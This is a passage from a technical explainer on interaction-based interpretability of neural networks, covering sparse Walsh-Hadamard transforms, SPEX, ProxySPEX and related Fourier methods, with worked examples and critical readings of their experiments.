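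Greedy selection can also miss the best set of features on trained networks. Koriche and Bounia trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 100 units, on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features, which they reduced to yes-or-no tests. The tables are small enough to compute the best possible set exactly. The spectral explainer found it in 246 of 270 runs, and greedy selection found it in 211. The spectral explainer also returned the same features in all six runs for each of the 45 combinations of dataset and set size, while greedy selection did so for only 24.

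The difference in quality was tiny, however. Greedy selection's error exceeded the best possible error by at most 0.018, and the spectral explainer's by at most 0.004. Greedy selection often missed the optimum on tic-tac-toe, where the label depends on lines of three squares, but even there its average error with five features was 0.254 instead of 0.249. These nine networks showed little sign of strong interactions that appear only when the whole set of features is present, although such interactions are easy to write down as formulas.

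The spectral explainer was also far slower, taking between 4 and 41 minutes to select five features, while greedy selection took a fraction of a second. The researchers set the margin $\varepsilon$ at 0.35, which is very loose, since no set can have an error above 0.5. On the credit-risk dataset, the best five features leave an error of 0.217, so the guarantee is only that the error will be below 0.567, which is true of any set. The actual results were much better than the guarantee, even though the researchers used 100 times fewer samples than their theorem requires. They did so after tests on hidden parities indicated that this was enough.

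Even with this reduction, their formula gives about 35 billion queries for 20 features and sets of five. Twenty yes-or-no features have only about a million possible inputs, so querying each input once would take far fewer queries and give every coefficient exactly. The search can help only when there are too many features to query every input.

Assuming that features are independent can produce impossible inputs. For the COMPAS dataset, which concerns criminal reoffending, the best three tests include "age over 31" and "age category: less than 25". Because the method samples these independently, some of its queries describe people who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that product distributions miss the dependencies in real data. They point to 2025 work by Heidari and Khardon that extends the Kushilevitz-Mansour search to Bayesian networks, which can represent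 these dependencies, though the extension so far handles only binary features.

On larger tables, with around 60 features, enumeration is infeasible. A run of the method took several hours, and its guarantee became trivial because the classifier's weight was spread over so many features that none passed the pruning step, and no set of the allowed size could improve on the empty set by as much as $\varepsilon$. The same program could handle more features when the function had a single heavy coefficient, and it found a hidden parity of three features among 128 in under four minutes. The networks trained on the larger tables did not have their weight concentrated in a few heavy coefficients.

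## How do error-correcting codes pick out interactions in long inputs?

A passage of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five words. Most methods that measure interactions list every set up to a chosen size and fit a weight to each one. Kang and colleagues note that this limits these methods to about 20 features in practice. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm avoids listing every set, but it needs hundreds of millions of queries or more for its guarantee to hold.

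The *sparse Walsh-Hadamard transform* needs fewer queries when only a few coefficients are large. Engineers call the Fourier expansion on bits the Walsh-Hadamard transform. Each small batch of queries gives sums of many coefficients, and carefully chosen masks make it possible to work out which coefficients went into each sum. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli, 2013) developed a version for exact answers. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) extended it to noisy ones, and SPEX (Kang and colleagues) adapts it to language models.

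### Sorting coefficients into bins

Take the function $f = 0.3\,\chi_{\{2\}} + 0.6\,\chi_{\{1,3\}}$ on four features, where feature 4 has no effect. The experimenter does not know this formula and can only query $f$.

We first try two masks, one that removes everything and one that keeps only feature 1, and get 0.9 and −0.3. Keeping feature 1 flips the sign of every term whose set contains feature 1 and leaves the other terms alone. Half the sum of the two answers, 0.3, is therefore the total of all coefficients on sets without feature 1, and half their difference, 0.6, is the total for sets with it. These two queries have sorted the 16 coefficients into two *bins* of eight. Engineers call this mixing of several coefficients into one total *aliasing*.

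We cannot tell from the totals which sets are responsible. To find out, the experimenter repeats the two queries with feature 2 kept in both masks. This *shift* flips the sign of every coefficient whose set contains feature 2. The experimenter does the same for features 3 and 4.

| Kept in both masks | Answer without feature 1 | Answer with feature 1 | Bin of sets without feature 1 | Bin of sets with feature 1 |
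|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| feature 2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| feature 3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| feature 4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The total for sets without feature 1 changes sign only when the masks keep feature 2, so it comes from the set {2}, with a coefficient of 0.3. The total for sets with feature 1 changes sign only when the masks keep feature 3, so it comes from {1,3}, with a coefficient of 0.6. This took 8 of the 16 possible queries. With 1,000 features, the same procedure would take 2,000 of the $2^{1000}$ possible queries, if the two coefficients fell into different bins.

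If the experimenter had instead sorted the sets by whether they contain feature 4, the coefficients for {2} and {1,3} would land in the same bin, because neither set contains it. The bin's total would be 0.9, and shifting by features 1, 2 and 3 would change it to −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. A shift can change only the sign of a single coefficient, so a change in the size of the total shows that the bin contains at least two coefficients.

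If the experimenter already knows about {2} from the earlier batch, they can subtract its contribution to these four totals, which is 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. This step, called *peeling*, leaves 0.6, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.6. The size is now constant and the sign changes only for features 1 and 3, which identifies {1,3}.

Peeling can find coefficients that share a bin with others in every sorting. Li and colleagues give an example with four features and coefficients of 2 on {2}, 4 on {2,3}, 1 on {1,3} and 1 on all four features. Sorting by features 3 and 4 puts {2,3} in a bin with {1,3}, and sorting by features 1 and 2 puts it in a bin with {2}. The first sorting also gives {2} its own bin, so the experimenter can decode {2} there and subtract it from the bin it shares with {2,3}, which leaves {2,3} alone.

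The test for a single coefficient can fail if several coefficients have the same size. Scheibler and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, but functions with outputs ±1 can violate that assumption. For example, Block 3 of TurboAE has four coefficients of size 0.5. If all four fell into one bin, the bin's total would be ±1 under every shift, and a test that shifts one feature at a time would wrongly identify a single coefficient of −1 on all five bits. Li and colleagues guard against such errors by adding random shifts, each of which would have a one-in-four chance of exposing the error in this example.

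### The general rule

To sort the sets into more than two bins, the experimenter chooses $b$ masks, writes them as the rows of a matrix $M$, and queries all $2^b$ combinations of them. "Combining" here means adding bit by bit modulo 2, so that a feature in two masks cancels. A shift $p$ is one more mask added to every combination. If $\ell$ is a string of $b$ bits that says which rows to combine, the answers are

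$$u(\ell)=f(M^{\top}\ell+p).$$

Write each set $S$ as a string $k$ of $n$ bits, with a 1 for each member. The sign of its parity function at this mask splits into two factors:

$$(-1)^{\langle k,\,M^{\top}\ell+p\rangle}=(-1)^{\langle Mk,\,\ell\rangle}\,(-1)^{\langle k,\,p\rangle}.$$

Only the first factor changes within the batch, and it is the same for all sets with the same $Mk$. A Fourier transform of the $2^b$ answers therefore returns one total for each possible value $j$ of $Mk$:

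$$U_p(j)=\sum_{k:\,Mk=j}(-1)^{\langle k,\,p\rangle}F(k).$$

The $i$-th bit of $Mk$ is 0 if $S$ contains an even number of the features in row $i$ and 1 if it contains an odd number. In the example above, $M$ had a single row with only feature 1. Unlike in Goldreich-Levin, the groups stay fixed, and the sign changes identify $S$.

Different matrices sort the same coefficients into bins in different ways. Suppose $K$ coefficients are nonzero, and $K$ is at most about the cube root of $2^n$. Li and colleagues prove that three groupings with $0.41K$ bins each are enough for peeling to find all the coefficients with high probability, provided that the experimenter can always recognise and decode a bin with only one. That is about 1.2 bins per nonzero coefficient in total. Each bin holds about 2.5 coefficients on average, but if they scatter at random, about a fifth of the bins hold exactly one.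 Decoding those coefficients and subtracting them from their bins in the other groupings leaves some of those bins with only one coefficient, which can be decoded in turn.

### Reading the signs through noise

The bins of a real network also contain a huge number of small coefficients, which disturb the totals and sometimes flip their signs. Li and colleagues treat this as a communication problem. The message is the string $k$, and each shift $p$ transmits one bit of it, which indicates whether $S$ contains an even or odd number of the features in $p$. The small coefficients act as noise that flips some of these bits.

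The simplest protection against noise is a majority vote for each feature, over many pairs of shifts that differ only in that feature. This requires on the order of $n^2$ shifts. An error-correcting code reduces this to the order of $n$ because each shift carries information about many features. With $K$ nonzero coefficients, the total number of queries then grows in proportion to $Kn$, as it does without noise.

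Li and colleagues prove that the probability of missing any coefficient tends to zero as $K$ and $n$ grow. Their proof assumes that the nonzero coefficients belong to sets drawn uniformly at random, that these coefficients all have the same size, and that the noise in each answer is independent and normally distributed. A set of features drawn this way from a 1,000-word text has about 500 members, whereas Kang and colleagues report that the large coefficients of language models mostly belong to sets of fewer than five. Li and colleagues remark that the result can extend to other distributions of sets, but their theorem does not cover those distributions.

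Suppose we choose eight words out of 1,000 and sort sets of words by which of the eight they contain. About 98% of all pairs contain none of the eight, so nearly every pair lands in the same bin. Later algorithms handle small sets explicitly. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020) reviews a 2019 family of such algorithms that needs $O(Kd\log n)$ queries when all $K$ sets have at most $d$ members, and slightly more when the function is only approximately sparse.

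### How SPEX finds small sets

SPEX fills the matrix $M$ with random bits, so each row contains about half of the features. Any two different sets then land in the same bin with probability $2^{-b}$, however small the sets are. Kang and colleagues use three independent matrices with $b=8$, so each matrix groups the sets into 256 bins. If a function had 100 large coefficients, each would share a bin with another about a third of the time in any one grouping, but only about 3% of the time in all three.

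The number of bins also limits how small a coefficient SPEX can detect. If $f$ is scaled to have a variance of 1, its squared coefficients are spread over 256 bins, so the coefficients in a typical bin add up to a disturbance of about $\sqrt{1/256}$, or 0.06. A single coefficient has to stand out against this disturbance, which shrinks as SPEX subtracts the terms it has found. If 1,000 words each contributed equally and independently to the output, each coefficient would be about 0.03 and SPEX would find few of them.

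The shifts come from a *BCH code*, a widely used type of error-correcting code. For example, if a bin contains one coefficient, which belongs to a single word out of 1,000, ten shifts can identify that word. Each word is assigned a ten-digit binary number, and the $i$-th shift keeps every word with a 1 in the $i$-th digit. The signs under the ten shifts then give the digits of the word's number. A BCH code extends this idea to sets of up to $t$ features and needs about $t$ times as many shifts. With $t=5$, the value that Kang and colleagues use, 1,000 features take 55 shifts.

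A BCH code adds redundant bits, called *check bits*, to a message so that a receiver can correct up to $t$ wrong bits. In SPEX, the message is the 1,000-bit string $k$, which marks the features that belong to the set. The signs under the 55 shifts supply the check bits, but the message itself is unknown, so SPEX fills it in with zeros and uses the decoder to correct the wrong bits. For a set of three features, the all-zero message has three wrong bits, and correcting them reveals the set.

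Wrong signs among the check bits count as errors too. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds whenever

$$\text{(features in the set)} + \text{(wrong signs)} \le t .$$

With $t=5$, a set of three features can tolerate two wrong signs, while a set of five can tolerate none.

SPEX decodes with the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, which converts the check bits into a polynomial whose roots mark the positions of the errors. This identifies the features in the set without trying out possible sets. The sign of a total near zero is unreliable, so if decoding fails, SPEX uses the sizes of the totals to choose other likely sign patterns and tries again. This can sometimes recover a set that exceeds the limit above. SPEX then checks that the decoded set belongs in the bin it came from and that its sign pattern closely matches the observed totals. A random wrong set would pass the first check only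 once in 256 times.

The last step is a form of peeling called *message passing*. For each decoded set, SPEX estimates the coefficient by undoing the sign changes and averaging over the shifts. It combines the estimates from every grouping where it decoded the set, subtracts the result from the matching bin in all three groupings, and tries to decode those bins again. It stops when no bin yields anything new. The sets and coefficients it found form the surrogate.

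The method needs about $C\,2^b\,t\log_2 n$ queries, where $C=3$ is the number of matrices. The exact count for 1,000 features is $3\times256\times56=43{,}008$, because each matrix needs one unshifted batch as well as the 55 shifted ones. Doubling the input length adds about five shifts, or 3,840 queries. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the network can process them in parallel.

SPEX has no guarantee like Goldreich-Levin's. The formulas for bins and shifts are exact, and the decoding condition is a theorem, but nobody has proved that enough bins of a trained network will satisfy that condition. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work. They also report that the original algorithm of Li and colleagues failed on every problem in their paper, so we can infer little from its proofs about how SPEX will perform on language models.

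### Accuracy by input length

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For sentiment analysis, they used 160 film reviews and a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that others had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The features were words, and the value function was the logit for "positive". They used 100 examples from each of the other two datasets, which test reading comprehension. HotpotQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its features were sentences. DROP's questions involve counting, adding or sorting, and its features were words. For both, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, and measured how probable its original answer remained under each mask.

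Among methods that ignore interactions, *Banzhaf values* give the most informative comparison. They come from fitting an additive model to uniformly random masks, and each equals −2 times the Fourier coefficient of a single feature. *Faith-Banzhaf* extends this fit to all sets of up to two, three or four features, where feasible. Every method received the same number of masks. The table gives faithfulness (R²) for SPEX / Banzhaf / Faith-Banzhaf, using the largest feasible set size for Faith-Banzhaf.

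| Features | Sentiment (words) | DROP (words) | HotpotQA (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 1.00 | – | 0.87 / 0.38 / 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 / 0.75 / 0.98 | – | 0.67 / 0.49 / 0.72 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 / 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.29 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.45 / 0.59 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 / 0.66 / – | 0.51 / 0.30 / – | 0.63 / 0.53 / – |
| 128–255 | 0.82 / 0.63 / – | 0.67 / 0.43 / – | – |
| 256–511 | 0.76 / 0.62 / – | 0.48 / 0.44 / – | – |
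| 512–1,023 | 0.73 / 0.61 / – | 0.55 / 0.48 / – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 / 0.59 / – | – | – |

In their published abstract, Kang and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 20% on long inputs over methods without interactions, which corresponds to about 0.2 in R². The differences in the table range from 0.04 to 0.24 for inputs of 64 features or more. In a conference poster, they report somewhat smaller gains for sentiment, from 0.19 at 64–127 words down to 0.09 for the longest reviews.

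On shorter inputs, SPEX is no more accurate than listing all the sets. Of the seven comparisons with Faith-Banzhaf, each method wins three and one is a tie. SPEX's advantage is that it still works when there are too many sets to list. Kang and colleagues also found that, for moderate lengths, listing all the small sets and fitting their Fourier coefficients directly is practical and typically beats Faith-Banzhaf. They suggest that a refined version of SPEX would choose between the two approaches.

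The perfect score on the shortest reviews is not very impressive, because SPEX uses 16,128 queries for 8 to 11 features, and 11 features have only 2,048 possible masks. Its query count exceeds the number of possible masks for inputs of up to 14 features, yet it scored only 0.87 on HotpotQA passages of 8 to 15 sentences. That shortfall probably comes from the decoding rather than from too few queries.

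On long inputs, the surrogates leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained. The unexplained share of the variance is 29% for the longest reviews, and between a third and a half for DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 64 or more features. The surrogates also get smaller as reviews get longer, from an average of 370 terms for reviews of 8–15 words to 82 terms for those of more than 1,000. Kang and colleagues treat the small number of terms as evidence of sparsity. But faithfulness also falls as reviews get longer, so another possible reason is that more of the variance lies in coefficients too small for SPEX to decode.

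SHAP's faithfulness was much lower, falling to −17.3 on the longest reviews, which is far worse than always guessing the mean. This is weak evidence about SHAP's usefulness, because SHAP's scores are designed to add up to the output for the complete input, while faithfulness measures how well a method predicts outputs for random masks.

The experiments also included smaller numbers of bins. Setting $b=4$ cuts the number of queries by a factor of 16, to 2,688 for 1,000 features. SPEX often still beat additive and pairwise models, while models with sets of three or four features tended to have too few samples to fit well.

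### Do the interactions match what people would expect?

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and averaged the share of marked sentences in each interaction. SPEX beat the methods that list all sets of up to three sentences by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 queries, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. But the poster's chart only goes up to about 30%, so most of the sentences in these interactions were unmarked.

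This test does not show that SPEX found the right combinations. An "interaction" of one marked sentence gets a full score, and so does any pair of marked sentences, whether or not they work together. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an outside assessment of several methods, makes the related criticism that the annotations are a flat set, whereas SPEX returns interactions. It describes SPEX as easy to transfer to other models, but notes that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets.

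In a longer and more convincing example, the question was on what day of the week a magazine comes out, given that it nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. The answer requires one article that names the award and another that says when the magazine, *TV Choice*, goes on sale. The input's 128 sentences form 341,376 sets of three, and the strongest one SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked. Methods that list all such sets could not run on an input this long.

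Kang and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose a few features to remove, then measured how much the network's output changed. On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX was about as good as pairwise methods for sentiment and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. However, the poster's charts show that removing up to seven features changed the output by only roughly 1% or less on these two datasets, while the changes for sentiment were often larger than the original logit.

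SPEX also works on images. The researchers divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into 48 patches, blurred different subsets of them, and measured the probability a vision-language model assigned to the caption "A dog playing with a basketball". Patches of the dog and the ball together raised the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Patches showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively, which suggests that they were partly redundant.

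### The altered trolley problem

The puzzle that GPT-4o mini got wrong 92.1% of the time is a variant of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether to divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the variant, the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. The model had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. There is no reason to pull the lever, so the answer is "true". GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so queries were the only way to investigate the mistake. Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the value function.

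SHAP assigned most of the blame to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original dilemma, so the researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

In a follow-up, Butler and colleagues tested these explanations by rewriting the puzzle. Replacing only "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This shows that SPEX had identified words that matter, and it is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the rewritten puzzles are ordinary texts with no words missing.

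The test does not establish how these words combine. If the mistake required all four words at once, replacing "trolley" alone should have prevented it. The result fits better with a model that recognises the dilemma from any one of several cues, although "tram" may be too close in meaning to "trolley" to count as removing it. Butler and colleagues do not report the effect of replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or four other words, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

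Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SHAP gave its most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores to the words around them. The SPEX surrogate gave negative effects to many words in the final sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain. This is odd because the sentence provides another reason not to pull the lever, but accuracy rose to 20.8% when the researchers deleted it. The surrogate had identified a real cause of the mistake, though only a partial one, because the model still failed almost four times out of five.

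### Limits that the developers acknowledge

Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail if the function is not sparse. They also warn against over-interpreting its results, since a list of interactions can be slow to read and hard to turn into an understanding of the model. The number of queries it needs also limits its use on large language models. SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, so it cannot use early answers to choose better queries later. The researchers suggest adaptive methods as one way to reduce the number of queries. Their successor to SPEX, ProxySPEX, needs fewer queries because it exploits a pattern in which of the interactions tend to be large.

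## Can fewer queries do the job?

SPEX requires complete, specially designed batches of queries. With random masks, the experimenter can use any number of queries and fit any kind of surrogate to the network's outputs. A simple surrogate takes fewer queries to fit, but it may be unable to represent what the network does, and more queries will not fix that. Methods that use fewer queries than SPEX therefore have to assume more about the network.

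### One weight per feature

The simplest assumption is that features act separately. *LASSO*, a form of linear regression, fits a constant and one weight per feature to the answers from $N$ random masks $m^{(1)},\dots,m^{(N)}$. Written with parity functions, it chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(f(m^{(j)})-w_0-\sum_i w_i\,\chi_{\{i\}}(m^{(j)})\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i| .$$

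LASSO penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which sets small weights to exactly zero. With many random masks, the parity functions of different features are almost uncorrelated, so each weight depends only on its own coefficient. LASSO moves the coefficient $F(\{i\})$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ to get the weight, or sets the weight to zero if the coefficient's magnitude is smaller than $\lambda/2$. Experimenters usually choose $\lambda$ by *cross-validation*, fitting on most of the masks, testing on the rest, and keeping the value that predicts best.

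LASSO needs few queries. Butler and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. These results suggest that the number of masks needed should grow in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

However, an additive surrogate can reproduce at most the share of the variance that the single-feature coefficients account for. That limit was one third in the example of "never" and "fails", and three quarters for the majority vote of three features. More masks make the weights more accurate but do not raise the limit. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, LASSO's faithfulness levels off as the number of masks grows, while that of a surrogate with interactions keeps rising.

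LASSO can include interactions if we add a weight for every pair, triple and so on. This takes only moderately more queries, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate sets. The obstacle is computation. The regression needs a column for every candidate set, and 300 words already form about 20 billion sets of five, so we need a way to choose which sets to consider.

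### Do large interactions come with smaller ones?

Statisticians often include a pair of inputs in a model only if its members also have effects of their own. *Strong heredity* requires this of both members and *weak heredity* of at least one, as Enouen and Liu (2022) explain in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*. They use a similar rule to search a trained network for interactions, one set size at a time. The search measures the interaction strength of each candidate set and considers a larger set only if more than half of its subsets passed the threshold.

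Butler and colleagues use the term *hierarchy* for the same property in Fourier coefficients: a large coefficient on a set comes with large coefficients on its subsets. To measure it, they list the $k$ sets with the largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they remove one feature at a time and count how often the smaller set is also on the list. The average share is the *direct subset rate*. Here is their example with $k=4$:

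| Set on the list | Sets with one feature removed | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 1 (by convention) |
| {1} | ∅ | 1 |
| {2} | ∅ | 1 |
| {1,3} | {1}, {3} | 1/2 |

The direct subset rate is $(1+1+1+\tfrac12)/4=7/8$. Butler and colleagues measured the rate on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image captioning task, and it stayed above 80% for every list length they tried.

A rate of 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because single features count as hierarchical whenever the empty set is on the list. A list with the empty set, 79 single features and 20 triples, but no pairs, would also score 80%. Butler and colleagues also report the *staircase rate*, the share of sets that can be built up from the empty set one feature at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. This rate would be 80% for the example list but was nearly 100% in their data, which rules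 out a list like that. The share of sets with *all* their subsets on the list was lower and fell somewhat as the list grew.

These measurements were made on surrogates that SPEX fitted, because nobody can compute the true coefficients for inputs this long. SPEX decodes small sets more easily than large ones, so it may have missed large sets that appear without their subsets. But Butler and colleagues kept adding masks until each surrogate's faithfulness exceeded 0.9, so what SPEX missed accounts for less than a tenth of the variance.

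### ProxySPEX step by step

ProxySPEX uses hierarchy to reduce the number of queries. It works as follows:

1. Draw random masks, each feature being present or absent with equal probability, and query the network on all of them.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the answers. This method fits a small decision tree, fits another tree to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of its output to the first, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Cross-validation selects the depth of the trees, their number and the size of the fraction.
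3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly. This takes no further queries.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. In the sentiment and captioning tasks, about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.
5. Optionally, fit the remaining coefficients to the network's answers again by regression, and use the new values if they predict better in cross-validation.

The third step relies on an algorithm that works from the leaves of a tree to its root. A leaf is a constant, so its only coefficient is on the empty set. Now take a node that checks feature $i$, and let $L$ and $R$ be the functions that the tree computes below it when $i$ is absent and present. Since $\chi_{\{i\}}$ is +1 when $i$ is absent and −1 when it is present, the function at the node is

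$$\frac{L+R}{2}+\chi_{\{i\}}\,\frac{L-R}{2}.$$

Each set $S$ from the two branches therefore gets half the sum of its two coefficients, and $S\cup\{i\}$ gets half their difference.

The example of "never" and "fails" fits a tree of depth two. The root checks "never", and both branches then check "fails". The leaves are 0 and −1 if "never" is absent, and −1 and +2 if it is present.

- In the branch without "never", the constant is $(0-1)/2=-0.5$ and the coefficient on {fails} is $(0+1)/2=0.5$.
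- In the branch with "never", the constant is $(-1+2)/2=0.5$ and the coefficient on {fails} is $(-1-2)/2=-1.5$.

At the root, we combine the two branches:

- $F(\emptyset)=(-0.5+0.5)/2=0$
- $F(\{\text{never}\})=(-0.5-0.5)/2=-0.5$
- $F(\{\text{fails}\})=(0.5-1.5)/2=-0.5$
- $F(\{\text{never, fails}\})=(0.5+1.5)/2=1$

These are the coefficients we found earlier by averaging over all four masks. A set can have a nonzero coefficient only if a single path from the root to a leaf checks all its features. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, each with $2^d$ sets of features along its path, so it has at most $4^d$ nonzero coefficients. A tree of depth 5 has at most 1,024, however many features the input has. For several trees, we add up their coefficients.

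### Which interactions can a greedy tree find?

A decision tree splits each node on the single feature that reduces the squared error most, so it never compares all sets of features. At the root, a split on feature $i$ reduces the mean squared error by $F(\{i\})^2$, so the choice there depends only on the single-feature coefficients.

After that split, interactions with $i$ become visible. In the branch where $i$ is absent, the coefficient on another feature $j$ is $F(\{j\})+F(\{i,j\})$, and where $i$ is present, it is $F(\{j\})-F(\{i,j\})$. Splitting both branches on $j$ reduces the error by the average of the squares of these two numbers, which is

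$$F(\{j\})^2+F(\{i,j\})^2 .$$

In the example, the split on "never" removes only 0.25 of the variance of 1.5, but the splits on "fails" then remove the other 1.25. The tree finds the large effect of the pair because "never" has a small effect on its own. In the same way, the tree can find a triple once it has split on two of the triple's members. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that greedy trees learn such "staircase" functions, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$.

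This fails for a pure parity. If the only nonzero coefficient belongs to a set of five features, no split reduces the error until a path has checked four of them. Until then, chance variation in the sample determines the splits. If a path's first four splits were random choices among 300 words, the chance that all four belonged to the set would be about one in 66 million. The greedy selection that fails on the Synergy Trap has the same weakness. Pure parities do occur in trained networks. One of the three blocks of TurboAE, the learned error-correcting code recovered with Goldreich-Levin, computes a pure parity of four bits.

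Butler and colleagues tested both cases on artificial functions. The first function had random coefficients on ten random sets of five features and on all their subsets. Boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, were far more faithful to this function than LASSO, neural networks and random forests, which average separate trees. The second function had coefficients only on the ten sets themselves. It was sparser, with ten nonzero coefficients instead of up to 311, but boosted trees performed poorly on it, so hierarchy matters more to ProxySPEX than sparsity.

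An experimenter can detect such a failure by measuring faithfulness on fresh masks. If the trees miss an interaction that accounts for a large share of the variance, the score will be low. But the experimenter cannot identify the cause from a low score alone, because many small coefficients would lower it in the same way as one missed parity.

### How many queries does it save?

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO and SPEX on four datasets. For an input with $n$ features, they gave every method $\alpha\, n\log_2 n$ masks, with $\alpha$ set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. The last column of the table gives the range of mask counts, from the shortest inputs with $\alpha=2$ to the longest with $\alpha=8$.

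| Dataset | Features | Inputs explained | Value function | Masks per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 256–512 words | 20 | logit of "positive" | 4,100–36,900 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several articles) | 64–128 sentences | 50 | perplexity of the original answer | 770–7,200 |
| DROP (questions on a paragraph) | 256–512 words | 50 | perplexity of the original answer | 4,100–36,900 |
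| MS-COCO (captioned images) | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | loss when matching image and caption | 710–4,400 |

The models were DistilBERT for sentiment, CLIP (which scores how well a caption fits an image) for MS-COCO, and a Llama language model for the two question-answering tasks. The paper's main text lists the Llama models as having 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion.

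On 1,000 fresh masks per input, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, and its lead grew with the number of masks. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger values of $\alpha$. The test used few queries for SPEX, which needs about 20,000 to find sets of up to five features among 100.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries, and give the sentiment and captioning tasks as examples. For 100 features, that would be 2,000 queries, or $\alpha=3$. The time saving is smaller because fitting the trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding. Overall, ProxySPEX was about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP. The speedup should be greater for large models, where queries take most of the time.

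The researchers also repeated a test from the SPEX experiments, removing the features that matter most according to each surrogate. For an additive surrogate, these are the features with the largest weights. With interactions, the best set to remove depends on how the features combine, so the researchers converted the surrogate into a sum of AND terms and chose the set using integer programming, a standard optimisation method for yes-or-no choices. Removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO selected. With the same masks, SPEX beat LASSO only on sentiment.

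ProxySPEX uses only random masks, which the experimenter can fix before seeing any answers. It therefore saves queries by assuming hierarchy, not by choosing later queries based on earlier answers. Butler and colleagues suggest such adaptive masks as a possible improvement.

### Attention heads, training images and neurons

The features can also be parts of the network or of its training data, although such experiments need more than query access. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the *attention heads* of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, components that carry information between positions in a text. They studied three layers (96 heads) at a time and set the outputs of random subsets of heads to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group of layers, they evaluated 5,000 subsets, which took about two and a half hours on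 one processor.

They then used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions. The reduced model was more accurate than models pruned with LASSO or by choosing the best of 5,000 random subsets, in all three groups of layers and at all three levels of pruning. But with 111 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences are not informative. Interactions between heads, particularly heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the surrogate's variance in later layers.

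In another experiment, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each "query" was a network trained on a random half of the images, and the value function was the network's margin in favour of the correct class on one test image. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 such networks that other researchers had already trained. For 60 test images, ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicate training images whose joint effect was less than the sum of their separate effects, and other pairs whose joint effect was greater than that sum. Butler and colleagues illustrate these pairs with pictures but do not check them by retraining without the images. They also acknowledge that their rule for separating the two kinds is a heuristic that sometimes mislabels a pair.

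In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) apply the Goldreich-Levin search to neurons. They record each neuron in a layer as on or off and treat an output logit as a function of the resulting pattern. They set the function to zero for patterns that never occur on real inputs, which are most of them.

This restriction creates a new problem when two neurons always have the same state on real inputs. Their joint parity is then constant, so adding both to a set does not change its coefficient, and the effect of a single neuron reappears as a large coefficient on a set of three. Activation Spectroscopy therefore tests each neuron before adding it to a set, and rejects it if a parity of the neurons already there predicts its state.

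Reing and colleagues tested their method on a network they trained on a known function of four bits. The method recovered the true importance of each bit exactly, while eight other methods were off by 0.03 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But importance here meant *influence*, which is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, so the comparison favours a Fourier method.

### Methods from 2026

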